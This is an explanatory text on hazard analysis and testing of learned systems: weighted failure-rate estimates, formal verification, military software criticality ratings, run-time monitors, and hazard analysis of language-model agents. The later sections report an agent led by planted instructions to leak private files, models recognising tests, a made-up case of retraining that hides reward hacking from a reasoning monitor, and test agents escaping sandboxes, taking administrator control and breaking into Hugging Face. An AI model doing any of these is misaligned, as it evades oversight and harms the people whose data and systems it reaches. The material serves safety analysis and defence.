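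The method assumes that the finished agent fails in ways related to its earlier failures. If the last stage of training introduced an entirely new weakness, the predictor would have no examples of it. Rerunning old failures is even less reliable, since one of the standing agents had learned to handle all of them but still failed in other situations.

Later researchers built on this idea. INDAGO searches for the starting conditions that a similar predictor rates as most dangerous, and *FairTest* (2026) reports that it found 50 per cent more failures than the best earlier method. In *DreamTest*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe a program that learns from the log how the agent acts and how its surroundings respond. The program plays out each candidate test step by step in this learned model, then uses the real simulator to run only the 50 tests it predicts are most likely to cause failures.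 In a parking task, these 50 tests revealed an average of 14.5 new failures, compared with 11.2 for the best competing method and 0.5 for random testing.

Xu and colleagues also found two ways in which earlier studies could overstate their success. First, the finished agent may no longer fail in situations logged as failures. When the researchers reran logged parking situations with the finished agent, it succeeded in 71 that had been recorded as failures, and the failure rate fell from 2.6 to 1.4 per cent. Second, some searches start from known failures and find them again. In a driving task, one search produced an average of 36.8 failures in 50 tests, but 33 of them were exact repeats from the log. A test report should therefore separate new failures from repeats and group the new ones by what the agent did, because 20 crashes at the same bend may have a single cause.

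The next table sets the gains beside the share of random tests that failed.

| Method and task | Random tests that fail | Gain over random testing |
|---|---|---|
| STARLA, pole balancing | 33% | 1.3 times as many failures |
| STARLA, valley | 13% | 1.2 times as many failures |
| DreamTest, parking | About 1% | 29 times as many new failures |
| Prior Random Testing, pole balancing | 0.2% | First failure in 8 times fewer tests |
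| Prior Random Testing, standing and walking body | 0.1% | First failure in 2.4 times fewer tests |
| Uesato and colleagues, driving | 0.1% | First failure in 198 times fewer tests |
| Uesato and colleagues, standing body | 0.0009% | First failure in 3,100 times fewer tests |

The agents and measures differ, so the table does not rank the methods. A gain means little without the failure rate under random testing, because when a third of random tests already fail, no method can find more than three times as many failures. The largest gains came with the rarest failures, which random testing is most likely to miss.

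### From failures found to a failure rate

A guided search deliberately over-represents difficult situations, so its raw failure rate is too high. Testers can correct for this if they know by how much they over-represented each situation. They give every test a weight:

weight = how often the situation occurs in use / how often it occurs in the tests

The estimated failure rate in real use is the sum of the weights of the failed tests, divided by the number of tests. A test's weight is its category's share of real situations divided by that category's share of the tests. Suppose 1 per cent of real situations are hard, but testers make half of their 1,000 tests hard. Each hard test has a weight of 0.01/0.5, or 0.02, and each easy test 0.99/0.5, or 1.98. If 40 hard tests and no easy ones fail, the estimate is 40 × 0.02/1,000, or 0.08 per cent, although 4 per cent of the tests failed.

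A single failure in an easy test would add almost 0.2 percentage points to the estimate, more than tripling it. The estimate is therefore fragile if the predictor overlooks a kind of failure. When the method works, however, it requires far fewer tests: Uesato and colleagues needed 15,000 weighted tests, compared with 510,000 random ones, to estimate the standing agent's failure rate to within a factor of three with 95 per cent confidence.

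The method also helps choose between agents. The researchers compared 50 versions of the standing agent from different points in training. After 500,000 random episodes, 36 had never failed, so random testing could not distinguish between them. Using weighted tests, they picked a version more than three times as reliable as the one chosen by random testing.

These weights require a description of how people will use the system, which reliability engineers call an operational profile. It divides use into kinds of situation, and the overall failure rate is

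u₁f₁ + u₂f₂ + u₃f₃ + …

where each u is the share of use that a situation accounts for, and each f is the failure rate in that situation. Changing the profile changes the answer even if the agent stays the same. If the delivery vehicle's success rate really is 57.6 per cent near the obstacle and 60.8 per cent elsewhere, its overall rate falls below 60 once more than a quarter of missions start near the obstacle. A warehouse with a crowded loading bay could exceed that share.

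The formula also shows where more tests would be useful. Suppose a car drives in thick fog on one trip in 1,000, and testers have 20 clean runs in fog. Those runs are consistent with a failure rate of up to 14 per cent, which contributes up to 0.001 × 0.14, or 140 failures per million trips. A total of 300 clean runs in fog would reduce that figure to about 10, but even millions of clean runs in sunshine would not reduce it.

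For classifiers, *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments* adds evidence about what happens close to each tested input, because a correct answer on one image is weak evidence about almost identical ones. The paper's model estimates the probability that the network misclassifies a random input in use. It does this by combining a usage profile, which describes how often inputs from each region are expected, with an estimate of how robust the network is within each region. As with any such estimate, its accuracy depends on the profile, and a team preparing a new product may have little data about how customers will use it.

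### What a mathematical proof can add

Formal verification tries to prove that a statement holds for every input in a defined range, including inputs that nobody tested. For a neural network, the statement might be that changing each pixel of a given image by up to 1 per cent never makes the network miss a pedestrian it detected in the original.

To see the basic idea, suppose a single unit computes 2x − y and replaces a negative total with zero. If x lies between 0.4 and 0.6, and y between 0.1 and 0.3, the total lies between 0.5 and 1.1. This proves that the output never exceeds 1.1 for any of the infinitely many inputs in these ranges. A program can pass such ranges from layer to layer, but they tend to become too wide because the calculation ignores how the outputs of different units are related. If two units both output x, their difference is always zero, but the ranges alone allow anything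 from −0.2 to 0.2.

Exact methods avoid this by treating the cases where each unit is positive or zero separately. With 300 undecided units there are 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 2 followed by 90 zeros. Solvers can rule out many of them at once, but the work can still grow very quickly. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments* names the size of the network and the number of its inputs as the main limitation of these exact methods. Methods that search for a damaging change can handle larger networks, but a damaging change may still exist even if they don't find one.

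Whether a proof is practical therefore depends on the network, the range of inputs and the statement to be proved. A supplier who reports that a network is "formally verified" should specify all three. A proof about changes of up to 1 per cent per pixel to 1,000 daytime images does not cover an image of a person in an unusual coat, which differs from all of them by far more. For a network with a few meaningful inputs, such as speed and distance, an analyst can state a hazard as a range, for example "speed below 5 metres per second and pedestrian within 3 metres", and ask for a proof that the network always brakes in that range.

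Proving properties of the whole system is harder because the network acts repeatedly on surroundings that respond. Lee and colleagues note that such proofs often use simplified models or cover only part of a system. In the AMLAS-RL example, the vehicle's network takes 48 sensor readings, but the verification team's mathematical model has only four variables: the stage of the mission, the remaining energy, and the distances to the obstacle and the unsafe zones.

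A checking program can calculate exactly how often the vehicle in this model reaches its destination. But the team estimated the model's probabilities from 5,000 trials, so the resulting 60.4 per cent success rate is subject to sampling error. If the success rate came directly from those trials, its 95 per cent interval would run from about 59 to 62 per cent, which is too wide to show that the vehicle meets its 60 per cent requirement. The published formulas for the check also swap the codes for arrival and collision. As written, they require the vehicle to crash in at least 60 per cent of missions, and a checking program would test that requirement instead of the intended one.

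## Rating the risk and choosing safeguards

After testing, a team has a list of hazards and, for some of them, a failure rate with a wide margin of error. It must then decide how much more work to do on each hazard, which safeguards to add and when to accept the remaining risk. The US military standard MIL-STD-882E covers all three decisions, but its rating scheme for software fits trained networks poorly.

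### Severity, control and the criticality index

The Department of Defense rates hardware risk by combining the severity of a possible mishap with its probability. A mishap is catastrophic if it could kill or totally disable someone, do irreversible damage to the environment or cost at least $10 million. The risk of a catastrophic mishap is high if the mishap is likely to happen at some time in an item's life, and serious if it is unlikely but possible.

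For software, the standard uses the software's degree of control instead of a failure probability. The team puts each software function into one of five control categories. The category and the severity together give a software criticality index from 1 to 5, which sets the minimum amount of analysis and testing.

Suppose the parcel robot could kill someone by falling down the stairs, which makes the severity catastrophic. The index for its neural network then depends on what the rest of the design lets the network do. The robot examples in this table are illustrative:

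| Control category | Role of the robot's network | Index | Minimum work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous | Drives the motors, and nothing else can stop a fall in time | 1 | Analyse requirements, architecture, design and code; test safety in depth |
| 2. Semi-autonomous | Drives the motors, but a separate edge sensor has time to cut the power | 1 | The same |
| 3. Redundant fault-tolerant | Proposes moves that a conventional program must approve, and several independent devices guard the stairs | 2 | Analyse requirements, architecture and design; test safety in depth |
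| 4. Influential | Tells a dispatcher which corridors are busy | 3 | Analyse requirements and architecture; test safety in depth |
| 5. No safety impact | Counts the parcels | 5 | None |

Unlike the risk priority number, the index requires no guess about how often the network fails. It does not estimate risk, because a network with an excellent test record gets the same index as one with a poor record in the same role.

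If the team skips work that index 1 requires, it must record the software's contribution to risk as high. The programme manager must then either pay for the work or prepare a formal case for accepting a high risk. Unfinished work counts as a serious risk at index 2, a medium risk at index 3 and a low risk at index 4.

Adding the edge sensor in category 2 leaves the index in this table at 1. For a less severe mishap, such as a permanent partial disability, the same sensor would improve the index from 1 to 2. A team that designs only to improve its index might therefore leave the sensor out, even though it would prevent many falls.

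### The gap at the top of the scale

In *Functional Hazard Analysis and Subsystem Hazard Analysis of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Functions*, Nagy and Sivapragasam (2021) tested the scheme on paper for the US Navy, using a fictional system they designed in which two walking robots deliver hazardous packages to one person. A neural network trained on synthetic images recognises the recipient from the side. Handing a package to the wrong person would be a catastrophic mishap.

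They found that an analyst can assign severity and control categories as usual, since neither depends on whether a function uses AI. The code-level work at index 1 is the difficult part. They name modified condition/decision coverage as one method, in which testers show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. For the rule "brake if the robot is moving and an edge is within two metres," three tests are enough: one where both conditions hold, one where only the first holds, and one where only the second holds.

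Testers can learn a lot from this about a program made of such rules, but a neural network's program has hardly any, and they are the same whatever the weights. A few inputs could be enough to cover all of the code, and a network with random weights would pass as easily as a trained one. Nagy and Sivapragasam conclude that a team probably cannot complete the index 1 work for a learned function. Testing every possible input would take far too long, even for small systems.

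The Air Force Life Cycle Management Center also reports, in *Using AI/Complex Functions to Support Safety Critical Functionality* (2022), that neural networks and similar designs typically do not meet some verification expectations for safety-critical aircraft software. The Center warns programme offices that they may need special architectures and tailored criteria, and advises them to consult its specialists early. Kroll and Berzins attribute the verification difficulty to the lack of a specification.

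Nagy and Sivapragasam recommend giving the network less control until better analysis methods exist. They recommend aiming for category 3 when the software can affect a catastrophic hazard. The team should first ask whether conventional code could do the job, perhaps by dividing the inputs into groups simple enough for ordinary rules. It should then document whether a person or a conventional device could check the network's decisions. If neither is possible, the team should record the network's expected success rate, where the training data came from and whether anyone independent will review them.

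In the delivery example, the designers could lock the package and have the robot release it only when the recipient enters a code and carries the right radio tag. If the network then picks the wrong person, the robot approaches a stranger but does not release the package. The team can analyse the lock's program line by line.

This advice is sensible but only narrows the gap. Index 2 still requires an analysis of the software's design, and Nagy and Sivapragasam ask what that means when even the developer has a limited understanding of how the network works. A team that cannot complete the analysis has to record a serious risk. The Department of the Air Force (2026) treats a serious software risk as high in its rules for one of its test centres, so moving from index 1 to index 2 would not by itself lower the recorded risk there. Nagy and Sivapragasam also report no results from a working system,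 since they were still building their fictional one.

### The standard in 2026 and the approach for road vehicles

The Pentagon has been considering a revision since September 2021, when it chartered a working group that could recommend revising the standard, cancelling it or adopting a standard from outside government. In October 2024, DeLuca and Vega said that if the group chose to revise it and its superiors agreed, the Air Force would publish a new edition, MIL-STD-882F, in increments and then start on an 882G.

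By mid-2026 no such edition had appeared. GlobalSpec's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023), a catalogue entry, lists Change 1 of September 2023 as the current version, and the Air Force test centre's rules of May 2026 rely on it. Change 1 dealt with harm to civilians, not with machine learning. The Department of Defense's *System Safety Engineering*, an undated page from the Pentagon's engineering office, says autonomous systems and AI make it imperative to develop the discipline further. Aircraft programmes have a newer airworthiness handbook, MIL-HDBK-516D, published on 29 May 2026 (lesliehenry1, *USAF Publishes MIL-HDBK-516D, Airworthiness Certification Criteria*, 2026). For now, a military team whose system has a learned component must tailor the existing software table and defend its choices.

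ISO 26262, the main safety standard for vehicle electronics, rates a hazard by its severity, by how often the car is in a situation where the hazard matters, and by how easily the driver or others could avoid harm. It too recommends modified condition/decision coverage at the strictest resulting level. ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), supplements ISO 26262 for learned components. The manufacturer derives the component's safety requirements from those of the whole vehicle, sets requirements for the training and test data, adds safeguards in the surrounding design, and tests the result. It then uses the evidence to argue that the vehicle is acceptably safe, and keeps checking that argument after release.

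This approach suits a neural network better than a list of code-level tasks, because a team can actually do the work. But it requires more judgment from the reviewer, who has to decide whether the argument is strong enough. Imrie and colleagues tested a delivery vehicle that came with such an argument, but the trials did not show that the vehicle met its own success requirement.

### Removing the hazard or restricting use

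Whatever rating a hazard receives, the team next has to choose safeguards. The military standard lists them in decreasing order of effectiveness: design the hazard out, change the design to make a mishap less likely or less severe, add protective devices, add warnings, and only then rely on signs, procedures, training and protective equipment. For a learned component, a team can work through the following order:

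1. Remove the hazard.
2. Restrict the operating limits.
3. Change the training data or the reward function.
4. Add run-time monitors and backup controllers.
5. Warn and instruct people.

The building's managers could remove the parcel robot's hazard by keeping the robot on a floor without open stairs. Then no mistake the network made about stair edges could cause a fall. A gate across the stairs is nearly as good, but someone can leave it open. Under the standard, a team can rate a hazard's probability as "eliminated" only if the mishap can no longer happen, and no amount of training or warning can justify that rating.

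Restricting the operating limits means using the system only in conditions where the evidence supports it, so someone or something has to notice when conditions approach the limit. The operators of the forest drone, for example, might limit it to light wind. Unless the designers add a wind sensor, a person has to read a forecast and decide whether to launch. The limit is then an instruction, which ranks at the bottom of the order. A limit that the machine enforces itself, such as a speed cap in the motor controller, ranks much higher.

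The system also needs a safe state it can reach after it crosses a limit. A parcel robot can stop when it detects a wet floor, but a drone caught by a gust halfway through a forest cannot, so its wind limit has to leave enough margin for it to land or turn back.

### Changing the data or the reward

If the hazard remains within the operating limits, the team can retrain the network. New training data can include cases where a shortcut gives the wrong answer, and a new reward function can penalise behaviour that the old one encouraged. The pedestrian-braking agent's collision penalty, for example, included 0.01v², which was too small to encourage braking at low speed. With 0.1v² instead, slowing from 5 to 4 metres per second would reduce the collision penalty by 0.9 points, which outweighs the braking penalty of little more than 0.1. The team would then have to test the new agent at every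 speed, since it might also start braking for people who had already crossed.

Changing how a learned component is trained counts as a design change, which the military standard ranks above protective devices. There is a good case for trusting retraining less than this ranking implies, because a team can read the code of a simple protective device and test it thoroughly, but can only estimate the effects of retraining from samples. Retraining is still worth doing because it can prevent the component from producing dangerous commands, but it should not be the only safeguard against a hazard that could kill.

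Retraining can also remove the evidence of a hazard without removing the hazard. In a made-up example, a language model writes out its reasoning before it answers. It takes a shortcut, a form of reward hacking, in 100 of every 1,000 tasks, and mentions 90 of these shortcuts in its reasoning. The developers retrain it with a penalty for shortcuts, but the penalty accidentally applies to its written reasoning too. After retraining, the model still takes 100 shortcuts in every 1,000 tasks but mentions only 40 of them.

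Anyone who counted only the openly discussed shortcuts would report a fall of more than half. A monitor that can catch only the shortcuts mentioned in the written reasoning would miss at least one in ten before the penalty and at least six in ten afterwards. A team that relies on such a monitor therefore has a reason not to base the penalty on the written reasoning.

An agent that writes nothing can learn to evade a check in a similar way. Suppose the developers of the parcel robot penalise it each time its edge sensor raises an alarm. The robot may learn to keep away from the edge, or to approach it at an angle that the sensor covers poorly. Both reduce alarms. To tell them apart, the team needs a measurement not used in training, such as the robot's distance from the stairs according to a ceiling camera.

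### Run-time monitors and backup controllers

A run-time monitor checks the system during operation. When it detects danger, it can block a command, replace it with a safe one or hand control to a backup. The formation-flying design that Hobbs and colleagues analysed has a conventional checking program and a safety pilot. This design suits the military rating scheme because the team can analyse the checking program's code to the standard of index 1, even though it cannot do the same for the network.

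The monitor has to act early enough to stop the parcel robot before the edge. On a dry floor, the robot stops with 0.15 metres to spare. At 1.5 metres per second, a monitor that delays braking by a tenth of a second would use up that margin. The team should therefore add the distance the robot travels while the monitor is computing to the stopping distance, and lower the speed if the total is too long.

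A backup controller also has to cope with the situations in which it takes over, which are likely to be difficult. A simple program may land a drone reliably from level flight but fail when the network has left the drone tilted and close to a tree. Tests of the backup should start from states that the system reached when the network failed.

How much a monitor helps depends on whether it fails in the same situations as the network. Suppose the network does not react to the stair edge on 1 approach in 1,000, and the monitor misses 1 dangerous approach in 100. If the two are independent, the chance that both miss is

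0.001 × 0.01 = 0.00001, or 1 in 100,000

Now suppose that a tenth of the network's misses also defeat the monitor, perhaps because both rely on the same smeared camera. The monitor still catches 99 per cent of the rest, so the chance becomes

0.001 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01) = 0.000109, or about 1 in 9,200

That is about 11 times worse. The Department of the Air Force points out that a hazard's probability means nothing without a period of exposure. If a fleet of these robots approaches the stairs 200 times a day, the independent monitor lets a robot through about once every 500 days, while the other lets one through about once every 46 days.

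A better monitor does little to fix this:

| Network misses that also defeat the monitor | Both miss, if the monitor misses 1 in 100 of the rest | Both miss, if the monitor misses 1 in 1,000 of the rest |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1% | 1 in 50,000 | 1 in 91,000 |
| 10% | 1 in 9,200 | 1 in 9,900 |
| 50% | 1 in 1,980 | 1 in 2,000 |

Making the monitor ten times as reliable makes the whole arrangement ten times as reliable if no misses are shared, but improves it by only 8 per cent if a tenth are shared. In that case, the money would be better spent on removing the causes of the shared misses.

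Those causes include a shared sensor, a shared power supply and, if the monitor is also a neural network, shared training data. The monitor may also share a wrong assumption with the network. In the roadworks example, a monitor trained to find painted lines could follow the same ground-off marking and confirm the network's distance estimate. A switch that detects the floor by contact in front of the robot's wheels shares almost nothing with a camera, so it fits the meaning of an "independent" safety mechanism in the military standard's control categories. A second program that reads the same camera image would not justify moving the network out of category 1.

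The team can estimate the shared portion by running the monitor on cases where the network failed, which a guided search can supply. Random cases are of little use here, because the network gets most of them right. The test needs many failures. A monitor that catches all of 30 failures could still miss almost one in ten in general, which is enough to lose nearly all the benefit in the example above.

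### Warnings and instructions

When design changes and protective devices do not reduce the risk enough, the team can warn people or tell them what to do. The Department of the Air Force puts the probability of human error in safety-critical work at between 0.001 and 0.1. If the network misses the stair edge on 1 approach in 1,000 and an attendant is meant to catch the misses, a miss will go uncaught on between 1 approach in a million and 1 in 10,000, depending on how reliable the attendant is.

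Even that range assumes that the attendant's lapses are independent of the network's errors. An attendant who has watched 999 safe approaches has little reason to be alert for the next one, and the Tempe crash showed how much can depend on one person's attention.

The Air Force test centre limits how much credit a team can claim for its safeguards. If a major safeguard depends on a person, the team may not rate the mishap's probability below "occasional," the third-highest of six levels. On the military standard's risk matrix, a catastrophic mishap at that level is still a high risk. The centre also does not accept signs, training and protective equipment, alone or together, as the only basis for a major reduction in risk.

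Instructions are still useful alongside other safeguards, especially for conditions that the machine cannot detect. They should be specific enough to follow. An attendant can act on "Do not start the robot until the landing is dry", but not on "Monitor the robot closely". Designers can also see from the first instruction what a sensor could check instead.

### When to reopen the analysis

A decision to accept a risk applies only to the system that the team analysed and the use that the team assumed. The Department of Defense therefore requires programme offices to keep looking for hazards after a system enters service. They must consider changes in the software, the hardware, the users, the interfaces with other systems, the way people use the system and the record of mishaps, and they need a procedure for telling the safety staff about such changes. This means nobody should be able to release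 new weights for a learned component without the safety staff knowing.

The Air Force test centre reviews high risks every year, medium risks every two years and low risks every three years, and reassesses all of them whenever someone modifies the system.

Retraining is a modification even if the developers changed only the data. The losses, the hazards and usually the control structure stay the same, so the team does not have to start the analysis again. However, the earlier test results no longer apply, and neither does any estimate of how often the network and its monitor miss the same things. That estimate depends on both components, so it changes with the network even if the monitor stays the same.

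A change in how or where a system is used can invalidate the analysis even if the software stays the same. If the managers move the parcel robot to a building with a glass wall beside the stairs, its camera may pick up reflections that never appeared in training. If the robot makes twice as many trips past the stairs with the same failure rate per trip, it will fall twice as often on average, and a risk that the managers accepted before may no longer be acceptable.

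The team can use incidents and near misses to check the numbers in the analysis. Suppose it calculated that the network and monitor would both miss the edge on 1 approach in 100,000, and this happens within the first 2,000 approaches. If the calculation were right, the chance of this would be about 2 per cent. If a tenth of the network's misses also defeat the monitor, the chance would be about 20 per cent. One event does not prove that the misses share a cause, but it is a strong reason to look for one before attributing the event to chance. The team therefore has to log such events even when a gate or an attendant prevented harm.

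Continued learning is the hardest case, because the system changes without anyone deciding to release a new version. Diemert and Weber (2023), in *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis*, extended STPA to systems that alter themselves in operation. They treat the part that makes the changes as a controller in its own right, with its own unsafe control actions. What the analyst has to check depends on the type of change. The parcel-robot examples here are illustrative:

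| Type of change | Example | What the analyst checks |
|---|---|---|
| Does not affect safety functions | Robot learns when to recharge | Whether the measuring or updating slows down a safety function |
| Choice among options that are safe in all conditions | Robot picks among speeds that are all slow enough for a wet floor | Whether a fault could apply an option outside the approved set |
| Choice among options that are safe only in some conditions | Robot switches between tested policies for dry and wet floors | Whether late or wrong information could select the dry-floor policy on a wet floor |
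| Options unknown before use | Robot retrains its policy on each day's trips | Whether the checks on each new policy work, and whether the robot can reach a safe state in time if they fail |

The method was applied to a water heater, a wireless sensor network and an underwater vehicle. The analysis of the water heater identified 8 unsafe control actions for one hazard, including a delay in updating the water flow that leads the system to pick the wrong settings and overheat. The analysis of the underwater vehicle identified 45 unsafe control actions for three hazards. In one scenario, a sensor slows down and the system relies on a faulty model of how speed affects accuracy, so the vehicle speeds up and records bad data even if every part of its steering works.

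The evidence for the method is limited. Diemert and Weber carried out all three analyses themselves, and did not compare the results with ordinary STPA or have a second team repeat the work. Their examples also change settings such as speed and sensor rates rather than a neural network's weights. The classification is still easy to apply to neural networks. A policy that keeps learning belongs in the last row of the table, where the analyst must check the most with the least to rely on.

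A team can often avoid that row by having the robot record its trips without learning from them. The developers can then retrain a copy of the policy, test it and release it as a new version. The robot improves more slowly this way, but the safety staff see each change before the robot uses it on the stairs. If conditions vary too quickly for that, the developers can prepare several tested policies and let the robot choose among them, with a check that the conditions each policy needs are met.

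## Hazard analysis of language-model agents

A language-model agent acts through software tools, such as a calendar, an email account or a command line. Developers usually train the underlying model partly by reinforcement learning. The model receives a task and works in a loop. At each step it can call a tool, and the tool's result is added to the model's input for the next step. In STPA, the model is the controller, its tool calls are control actions and the results are feedback.

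### Losses, actions and tests

The losses from language-model agents are often leaked data, damaged computer systems and unauthorised actions. Tool calls that are each harmless can cause these losses in combination. In *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026) mention a case on GitHub in which planted instructions led an agent to read private files and then publish their contents. An agent may need to read private files and publish content in its ordinary work, so a list of forbidden tools would not have helped.

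The set of possible actions is also open-ended. The pedestrian-braking agent chooses among four actions, but an agent with a command line can write and run any program. Because an analyst can't list every program, the analysis lists their effects, such as reading private data, changing a record, sending something outside the organisation or gaining a new permission. The analyst then checks each effect against the four types of unsafe control action, as with any other command, although the list may be incomplete.

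A third difference is that the model may recognise a test. According to The Decoder, a study by OpenAI and Apollo Research tried training methods against covert deception but found signs that the models knew they were being tested, which casts doubt on the results. Suppose a model recognises 80 per cent of tests and behaves perfectly in those. After 300 tests without a failure, the usual calculation puts its failure rate below about 1 per cent. But only about 60 of those tests were informative, so the upper limit should be about 5 per cent, and the testers have no direct way to know this.

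The analyst should include a loss scenario in which the developer releases a model because distorted test feedback showed no problems. Monitoring the model in limited use gives the developer a second source of feedback. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model for long tasks that failed during internal use in ways the earlier evaluations had not captured. The company paused access, built new tests from those failures and added monitoring of whole sequences of actions before it restored limited access.

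### An early attempt: code-writing models

OpenAI's *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), which describes the code-writing model Codex, includes a short hazard analysis, partly to encourage other research projects to do the same. *A Hazard Analysis Framework for Code Synthesis Large Language Models* (Khlaaf, Mishkin and colleagues, 2022) sets out a fuller procedure.

"A Hazard Analysis Framework for Code Synthesis Large Language Models" measured what Codex, a code-generating model, could do before listing any hazards. A conventional analysis assumes that a machine's abilities are roughly known, but Codex's were not. The model could keep track of two or three related variables but struggled with four or more, and it failed to coordinate processes running at the same time.

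The team then defined four losses: direct harm, incitement or manipulation, discriminatory harm, and errors of judgement with serious consequences. Each hazard received a severity from 1 (catastrophic) to 4 (minor) and a probability from A (frequent) to E (improbable). Three of their entries, slightly shortened, were:

| Hazard | Rating before controls | Main controls | Rating after controls |
|---|---|---|---|
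| States or others can build weapons and other safety-critical systems more easily | 1E: acceptable with management review | Limits on use and on generating helper functions | 3E: acceptable with management review |
| Codex writes code that disproportionately harms some groups | 2B: unacceptable | Usage policies, blocked completions, better data | 2C: senior managers decide |
| Codex adds bugs to code that already has bugs | 2B: unacceptable | Security tools, targeted training | 2C: senior managers decide |

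In the first row, the controls reduce the severity rating from catastrophic to major, but limiting how often people use Codex would not make a weapon less deadly. The "improbable" rating also depends entirely on what Codex could not yet do. Khlaaf and colleagues recognised this and named continuous evaluation of the model's abilities as the check. A team cannot justify reusing such a rating for a newer model without repeating the evaluation.

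The severity scale is also ambiguous. It rates any "direct harm", which is defined to include emotional injury, as catastrophic, but rates an injury without lasting effects as minor. Two raters could therefore put the same event at opposite ends of the scale.

Codex only suggested code, and a person decided whether to run it. Khlaaf and colleagues already worried that programmers would trust it too much and stop checking its code. An agent that runs its own code removes this human check, so it needs another safeguard between the model and its tools.

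### From hazards to rules on tool calls

Doshi and colleagues propose a separate program that checks each tool call against rules derived from a hazard analysis. Their example is an agent that resolves calendar clashes using three tools, which list events, change an event and send email. The user books treatment for a sexually transmitted disease at noon, when they already have a meeting with a colleague, Bob. The agent moves the meeting to 3 p.m. and tells Bob that the reason is the user's treatment for the disease.

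No attacker is involved, and every tool works. The method goes as follows:

1. List the people affected: the user and the other people at the user's meetings.
2. State the losses, as in any STPA. For the user, one is a leak of private information. For the others, one is late notice of a change.
3. Look for behaviour that could cause each loss, such as private information in an email.
4. Decide which losses matter enough to address, and write requirements. An email may give only essential details of the event, with nothing private unless the user authorises it. The agent must promptly tell all other attendees about any change.
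5. Turn the requirements into rules that a program can check. An event's details are private to anyone not attending it, and information derived from private information is at least as private. No email may contain data that is private to its recipient. One email to each attendee must directly follow every call to the tool that changes events.
6. Enforce the rules outside the model, by intercepting each tool call before it runs.

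The checking program can treat a call, or a sequence of calls, in four ways:

| Treatment | Use in the calendar example |
|---|---|
| Block | Private data would go into an email |
| Require | Each attendee must get an email after a change |
| Allow without asking | The first email to each attendee after a change |
| Ask the user | Whether an email should include private information |

To apply these rules, the program must be able to identify private data. The Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools, offers only optional hints about this. Doshi and colleagues would require every tool to have labels stating what it can do, how confidential its data are and how far its output can be trusted. A label can also be "unsure," which could trigger a question to the user.

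In the example, only the user attends the medical appointment, so its title is private to the user. The program would block an email to Bob that mentions this title, but an email to him may include the meeting's title and new time because he attends the meeting.

The word "derived" is hard to apply because the model has read the whole calendar before it writes to Bob, so anything it writes might derive from the appointment. If the program treats every email as derived from the appointment, it blocks them all, although another rule requires one. The most cautious policy that Doshi and colleagues suggest, no email after the agent has listed the calendar, creates the same conflict, because the agent has to list the calendar to find the clash. Their other suggestions avoid the conflict by having the program hide unrelated events while the model writes, or allow only approved templates. A template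 with blanks for the meeting's title and new time would be enough here.

The two rules also leave hazards uncovered. The paper notes that the agent might move a meeting that should not move or delete an important event, but it derives no rule for either risk. An email that gives Bob the wrong time would satisfy both rules. So would an email about a change that the calendar rejected, because the email rule applies to every attempt to change an event. The paper's shortened version of STPA omits the control diagram and the table of unsafe control actions. Asking when an email would be too early, which is part of filling in that table, could have exposed the problem with rejected changes.

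Doshi and colleagues tested the idea only on a formal model written in Alloy, a language for describing systems in logic. A program searched all sequences of steps up to a fixed length. It quickly found leaks without the rules and none with them. The rules still allowed harmless sequences, such as moving an event and notifying people, so they are consistent with useful work in the model. The team had not yet built the checking program, tried it with real tools, or measured how often it would interrupt users. The guarantee also depends on correct labels, since the rules would not prevent the leak if the calendar labelled the appointment "public."

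The paper covers only agents with one narrow task, because nobody can state precise safety requirements for an agent that may do anything. Developers use agents with much wider powers on their own computers, where the safeguards include people and company procedures as well as programs.

### Who controls an agent inside its developer

In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci and three co-authors used published safety policies, risk reports and laws to work out how a generic AI company controls an internal coding agent. They listed 21 control relationships, each with a controller, a control action, the thing being controlled and the feedback the controller gets.

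Four control actions have no named holder:

- keeping the rules on what the agent may access up to date
- assessing catastrophic risk from internal use and writing the quarterly summaries that Californian law requires
- pausing or restricting a model, or switching to a weaker one that the company trusts more
- reporting safety incidents to the regulator

Five of the 21 relationships have no feedback channel. Two of these belong to the executive in charge of safety, who decides how far to scale up models and may authorise temporary internal use before a full audit. The public documents don't show how this executive would learn that such a decision had turned out badly. Employees can report worrying behaviour, but they have no channel for learning what happened to their reports.

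The company's technical safeguards are better specified, but the documents don't identify who writes the policies that these safeguards enforce. A filter on the agent's commands may work correctly while exceptions accumulate in its list of permitted commands. Reviewers who see each code change would still miss the gradual loosening of the rules.

Carlucci and colleagues also report that one named person can expand a model's deployment and nobody can reduce it. Their own table weakens this finding a little, because it shows that the safety executive can restrict deployment as part of scaling decisions. But no named person can withdraw permission once the model is in use.

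These gaps are in public documents, and a company may have filled them internally. An analyst inside a company can still usefully begin by asking who can stop the agent today and what that person would have to see before stopping it.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. The main accounts are two from OpenAI, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and a longer technical report, and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

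The ExploitGym evaluation measures whether a model can exploit weaknesses in software. Each agent had to use a particular weakness to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag. OpenAI ran the agents without many of the safeguards in its products to measure their full ability. The agents worked in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers, and were not supposed to reach the internet or each other, but they could install software through a shared internal service that had internet access.

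| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, an agent leaves a note on the shared service asking others for a missing file |
| Late May | Agents reach the internet through the service, and an internal team notices some of this activity |
| 27 June | An alert leads responders to agents that are using the service as a message board and as a route through the network |
| 4–6 July | Agent activity knocks out the service; OpenAI finds that someone has taken administrator control of it and rebuilds it |
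| 7 July | Cybersecurity evaluations resume |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again and set up a new message board |
| 10–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face and copy private code and some internal data |
| 19–20 July | Another alert leads OpenAI to stop the evaluation and then to connect it with the break-in |

According to OpenAI's technical report, on-call staff advised after the 27 June alert that there was no need to stop the evaluation. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents also got into the systems of a customer of the cloud company Modal Labs and an account at another service.

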